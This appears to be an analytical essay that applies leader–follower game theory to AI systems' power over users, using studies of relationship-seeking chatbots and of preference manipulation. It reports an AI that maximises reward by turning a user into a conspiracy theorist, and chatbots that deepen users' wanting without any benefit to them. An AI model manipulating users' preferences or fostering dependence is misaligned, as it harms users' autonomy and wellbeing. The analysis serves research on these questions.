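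*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that AI systems can have such an effect. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of a language model and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions relationship-seeking, with humour, claims of feelings and a personal interest in the user, and others cold and formal.

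In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth, only 4 points more. People's sadness when conversations ended rose over the month, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end, people who had used these versions scored about 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Among all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour added one such person for every 23 exposed to it, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters.

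Participants' stronger desire for the AI seems to reflect a change in preferences rather than learning that it was good for them. They did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, they felt less understood as the weeks went by, and Kirk and colleagues detected no benefit to their emotional or social health. However, the average effects were modest, and most of the measures relied on self-reports. Participants could also choose to spend time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did, with odds about twice those after a single conversation. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

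In a leader–follower model of a company that sells such a chatbot, the extra demand would count as a best response because the customer wants more companionship and buys it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends a standard model of AI decision-making to represent such changes. At each step, a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The function R_θ gives the value they place on what happens when they are in that state. The AI's action affects both the state of the world and the person's next θ.

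In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he values this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values it at 100. If the AI shows him one at each of five steps and adds up the values he assigns at the time, the total is 300, because only the first counts against it. An AI designed to maximise this total will therefore convert him. An AI that always went by Bob's initial preferences would leave him alone, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one.

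Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. Every rule either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that it would have the AI do nothing in many settings. Their extension therefore shows the AI's influence on Bob, but not whether that influence leaves him better or worse off.

### Options removed before the game starts

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who study only how people make decisions miss a second face of power, the power to keep an issue from coming up for decision. A game's payoff table can't show this power because it lists only the options that are left.

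Suppose an AI assistant is worth $30 a month to a customer, who could instead use a free rival worth $20. The company selling the assistant commits to a price, and the customer accepts or refuses. The customer will pay up to $10, so the company charges that. The company then buys the rival and shuts it down.

| | Company's price | Customer's gain from accepting | Customer's gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
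| Free rival available | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| Rival shut down | $30 | $0 | $0 |

The company triples its price, even though it moves first in both games and the customer best responds in both (accepting when indifferent). In each game, the customer does no worse by accepting than by refusing, so the $20 loss appears only when we compare the two games. In *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe makes a similar complaint about rational choice theory in general, which he says tends to treat institutions as voluntary cooperation that benefits everyone, when some benefit the people with the power to impose them and harm others.

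Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed public votes in which the fallback limits what the proposer can get. A school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget makes a proposal, and voters can only accept it or revert to a fallback level fixed by law. Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend $10 million and minds overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is $8 million, this voter will accept up to $12 million. If it is zero, the voter will accept up to $20 million. Romer and Rosenthal point out that, paradoxically, most voters may be better off if officials can raise some taxes without asking them. In this example, letting officials spend $8 million without a vote lowers the budget from $20 million to $12 million.

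Until 1987, when voters in an Oregon school district rejected a proposed levy, the fallback was often at or near zero. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this safety net sharply limited officials' ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the alternative. Officials still proposed and voters still responded, so a change in the order of moves can't explain the result.

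Oregon's officials hadn't chosen the low fallback, so one could call it luck rather than power. *power and luck* (2012) describes how the political philosopher Brian Barry separated the two. Luck is an actor's chance of getting what they want without trying, and power depends on how much trying increases that chance. Applied to the size of the budget, this means that a bad fallback gives officials less luck and more power. A proposal raises the budget by $20 million when the fallback is zero, but by only $4 million when the fallback is $8 million.

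This test leaves out who made the fallback bad. A company whose rival happened to go bankrupt can charge the same $30 as a company that shut its rival down, but only the second company also used power beforehand.

Controlling the agenda also differs from being able to commit. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model an agenda setter who can't commit to future proposals and adapts each one to what voters have already accepted. If policies can vary in enough ways, as when voters are dividing up a budget, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial fallback, so being able to commit would add nothing to her power. Romer and Rosenthal's conclusion that the fallback matters so much therefore depends on their assumption of a single vote on a single amount.

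We can add the earlier move to the model as a stage in which the company decides whether to shut the rival down. By backward induction, it would pay up to $20 a month per customer to do so. Debnam's *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) raised a similar objection to Bachrach and Baratz, arguing that ordinary analysis of decisions can handle everything their idea requires.

In *Power in Game Theory*, Prates builds the removal of options into the definition of a game. A player with power can delete some of another player's strategies, and Prates measures this power by dividing the powerful player's expected payoff after the deletion by its payoff before. If the leader in the two-by-two game could delete L, its equilibrium payoff would rise from 2 to 4, so its power would be 2. Like Letchford's ratios, this number would change if we added a constant to every payoff.

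These repairs require a list of the missing options. Rivals that existed and closed are easy to list, but it is much harder to list those that were never founded because their would-be founders expected the company to buy or undercut them. A model that omits this second group will make the company look less powerful than it is.

### Many people facing one system

A widely used AI system has millions of followers, and a model with one follower can be badly wrong about what they will accept. Suppose a company with 100 customers introduces terms that cost each of them $5 a month and earn the company the same amount. It will restore the old terms only if at least 40 customers suspend their accounts, which costs each of those customers $2.

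| Customers who suspend | Cost to each who suspends | Cost to each of the others | Total cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | $5 | $500 |
| 1 | $7 | $5 | $502 |
| 40 | $2 | $0 | $80 |

It is an equilibrium for nobody to suspend, because a customer who acted alone would pay $2 without changing the terms. It is also an equilibrium for exactly 40 to suspend, because if one of them dropped out, the new terms would stay and that customer would lose $5 instead of $2. The same customers may therefore accept the terms or defeat them, depending on what they expect of each other. Even if they all expect to win, each would rather be one of the 60 who pay nothing.

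If we modelled the customers as a single follower, that follower would spend $80 to save $500, and we would conclude that the company can't impose the terms. The company has power because the customers decide separately.

The company can also pay to keep its customers from acting together. Suppose it promises slightly more than $3 to each of 61 customers if they keep their accounts open. Each does best to accept, even if they would have been the deciding fortieth customer to suspend, because the new terms now cost them slightly less than the $2 they would lose by suspending. The other 39 can't reach 40 without them. The company pays about $183 to keep terms worth $500. Although the 61 customers all acted in their own interest, each is nearly $2 worse off than under the old terms.

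Models with several followers can represent followers organising against the leader, but they often allow more than one outcome, so we can't predict from the payoffs alone whether the followers will manage to organise. That depends on whether they can communicate, whether they trust each other and whether they know how many others object.

People can also weaken each other's position even when they have no conflict with the leader, as the singer's fans did to the listener who wanted calm music. Another of Shirali's examples is a chatbot that charges for each request. If most users are students who benefit from long conversations, an engineer who wants a quick answer is in the same position as that listener.

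Some effects exist only at the level of a population. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research in which access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the group's work less varied. A model with one follower would show the improvement but not the loss of variety. Adding followers fixes this only if the payoffs include the value of variety.

### Whose commitment is it?

The leader in these models is a single agent with its own aims. An AI system's policy may instead come from its developer, the business that deploys it or the person using it. Economists have studied a similar problem, called strategic delegation. The owner of a firm can gain by handing decisions to an agent whose aims differ from the owner's, because a rival who knows about the delegation and the agent's aims will respond differently. Schelling observed that people who make threats sometimes employ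 agents known to be willing to carry them out.

Suppose the owner of firm 1 in von Stackelberg's duopoly lets a software agent choose output, and programs it to act as if each unit sold brought in $30 more than it does. The agent maximises q₁ × (150 − q₁ − q₂), so its best response is (150 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best response is still (120 − q₁)/2. Both equations hold when firm 1 produces 60 and firm 2 produces 30. These are the same outputs as when firm 1 leads, even though the agent and firm 2 choose at the same time. The owner earns $1,800 instead of $1,600.

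The owner is the leader and commits by choosing the agent's objective. If we treated the agent as the player, we would see an ordinary Nash equilibrium and no leader. The commitment works only if firm 2 can see how the agent works and doesn't expect the owner to reprogram it. If both owners use such agents, each does best to exaggerate the value of a unit by $24. Each firm then produces 48 units and earns only $1,152, so both owners would be better off if they both chose output themselves.

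The person who controls a commitment may not be the one who gains from it. For example, a seller might use a negotiating assistant whose developer set a minimum price that the seller can't change. Buyers who know this pay more, and the seller keeps the money. But the developer, not the seller, has power over the buyers in Dahl's sense, because the developer's choice changes what they do. If the seller could set the minimum, the seller would have both the power and the profit. If the assistant chose the minimum itself, in pursuit of aims that nobody had given it, the assistant would be a leader.

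In their experiment, Kirk and colleagues could make the same language model warm or cold by changing one number, so they controlled its influence on participants. It is less clear who controls the influence of commercial systems. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 leading models and found that those released later, between 2023 and 2025, tended to be more relationship-seeking. They suggest that training may be responsible, because developers typically optimise for people's approval in single interactions, when relationship-seeking behaviour is most appealing. If so, developers have committed to a policy without working out how users will respond over several months. They still change what users do, but they aren't leaders in von Stackelberg's sense, because those leaders predict the response and choose their commitment accordingly. Some companies now let users choose between a warm and a professional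 tone, which gives the follower some control over the leader's policy.

### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Suppose a woman values her day off at $50. An employer promises her $80 to work instead, so she gets 80 if she works and 50 if she doesn't. A blackmailer demands that she work for nothing and threatens to cost her $80 if she refuses, so she gets 0 if she works and −30 if she doesn't. Working is better for her by $30 in both cases, so a leader–follower model predicts that she will work in both.

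Compared with an undisturbed day off, the promise leaves her $30 better off, while the threat leaves her $50 worse off. Other cases are less clear because people can disagree about which alternative to use for the comparison. The customer who pays $30 for the AI assistant is no worse off than with no assistant, but is $20 worse off than with the free rival. Whether the company has exploited this customer depends partly on whether it was entitled to shut the rival down, which isn't in the payoffs.

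Prates reports finer distinctions by the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg. A uses force by physically preventing B from doing something, and coerces B by getting B to give in to a threat. A influences B by providing information that changes how B sees the available options. If A also hides the purpose of providing it, A manipulates B.

Most of these can be translated into a game. Force deletes an option, coercion is a threat in a response rule, and influence is a message like the shopping assistant's. Manipulation is harder to capture because the follower in the standard model responds to the leader's commitment and doesn't need to know the reason for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent, and notes that much of AI's influence is benign or even beneficial. An extended model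 could represent the lack of awareness by making the follower uncertain about the leader's aims, but it would still have no way to represent consent in a payoff table.

One can defend the models by arguing that power can be measured without deciding whether it is legitimate. People can agree on how much power a judge or a kidnapper has over a prisoner before they agree on who ought to have it. If only illegitimate influence counted as power, people with different moral views would get different numbers for the same game. Dahl's and Harsanyi's definitions avoid this by leaving legitimacy out.

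But anyone who applies such a measure has already made some of these judgements. They have to choose a baseline, decide which options the follower should have had and, if preferences change, decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues found that changing the story in Bob's example could change people's verdict even when the mathematics stayed the same. The AI might, for instance, be getting Bob to take up exercise, which he dislikes at first but later values. The researchers conclude that the formal structure may not be enough to identify the right objective. People must therefore agree on the baseline and the preferences before they can measure a leader's power without settling whether it is legitimate, and they can't use the measure to reach that agreement.

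Legitimacy can also help predict what followers will do. People accepted punishment from the self-driving car on the one-lane bridge much more readily than extortion in the prisoner's dilemma. A modeller can add a concern for fairness to the follower's payoffs, but must first find out what the follower considers fair.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to limit an AI system's power over its users. A limit based only on how much the system changes their behaviour would restrict an open promise as much as a threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that efforts to minimise manipulation could also make AI systems less useful.
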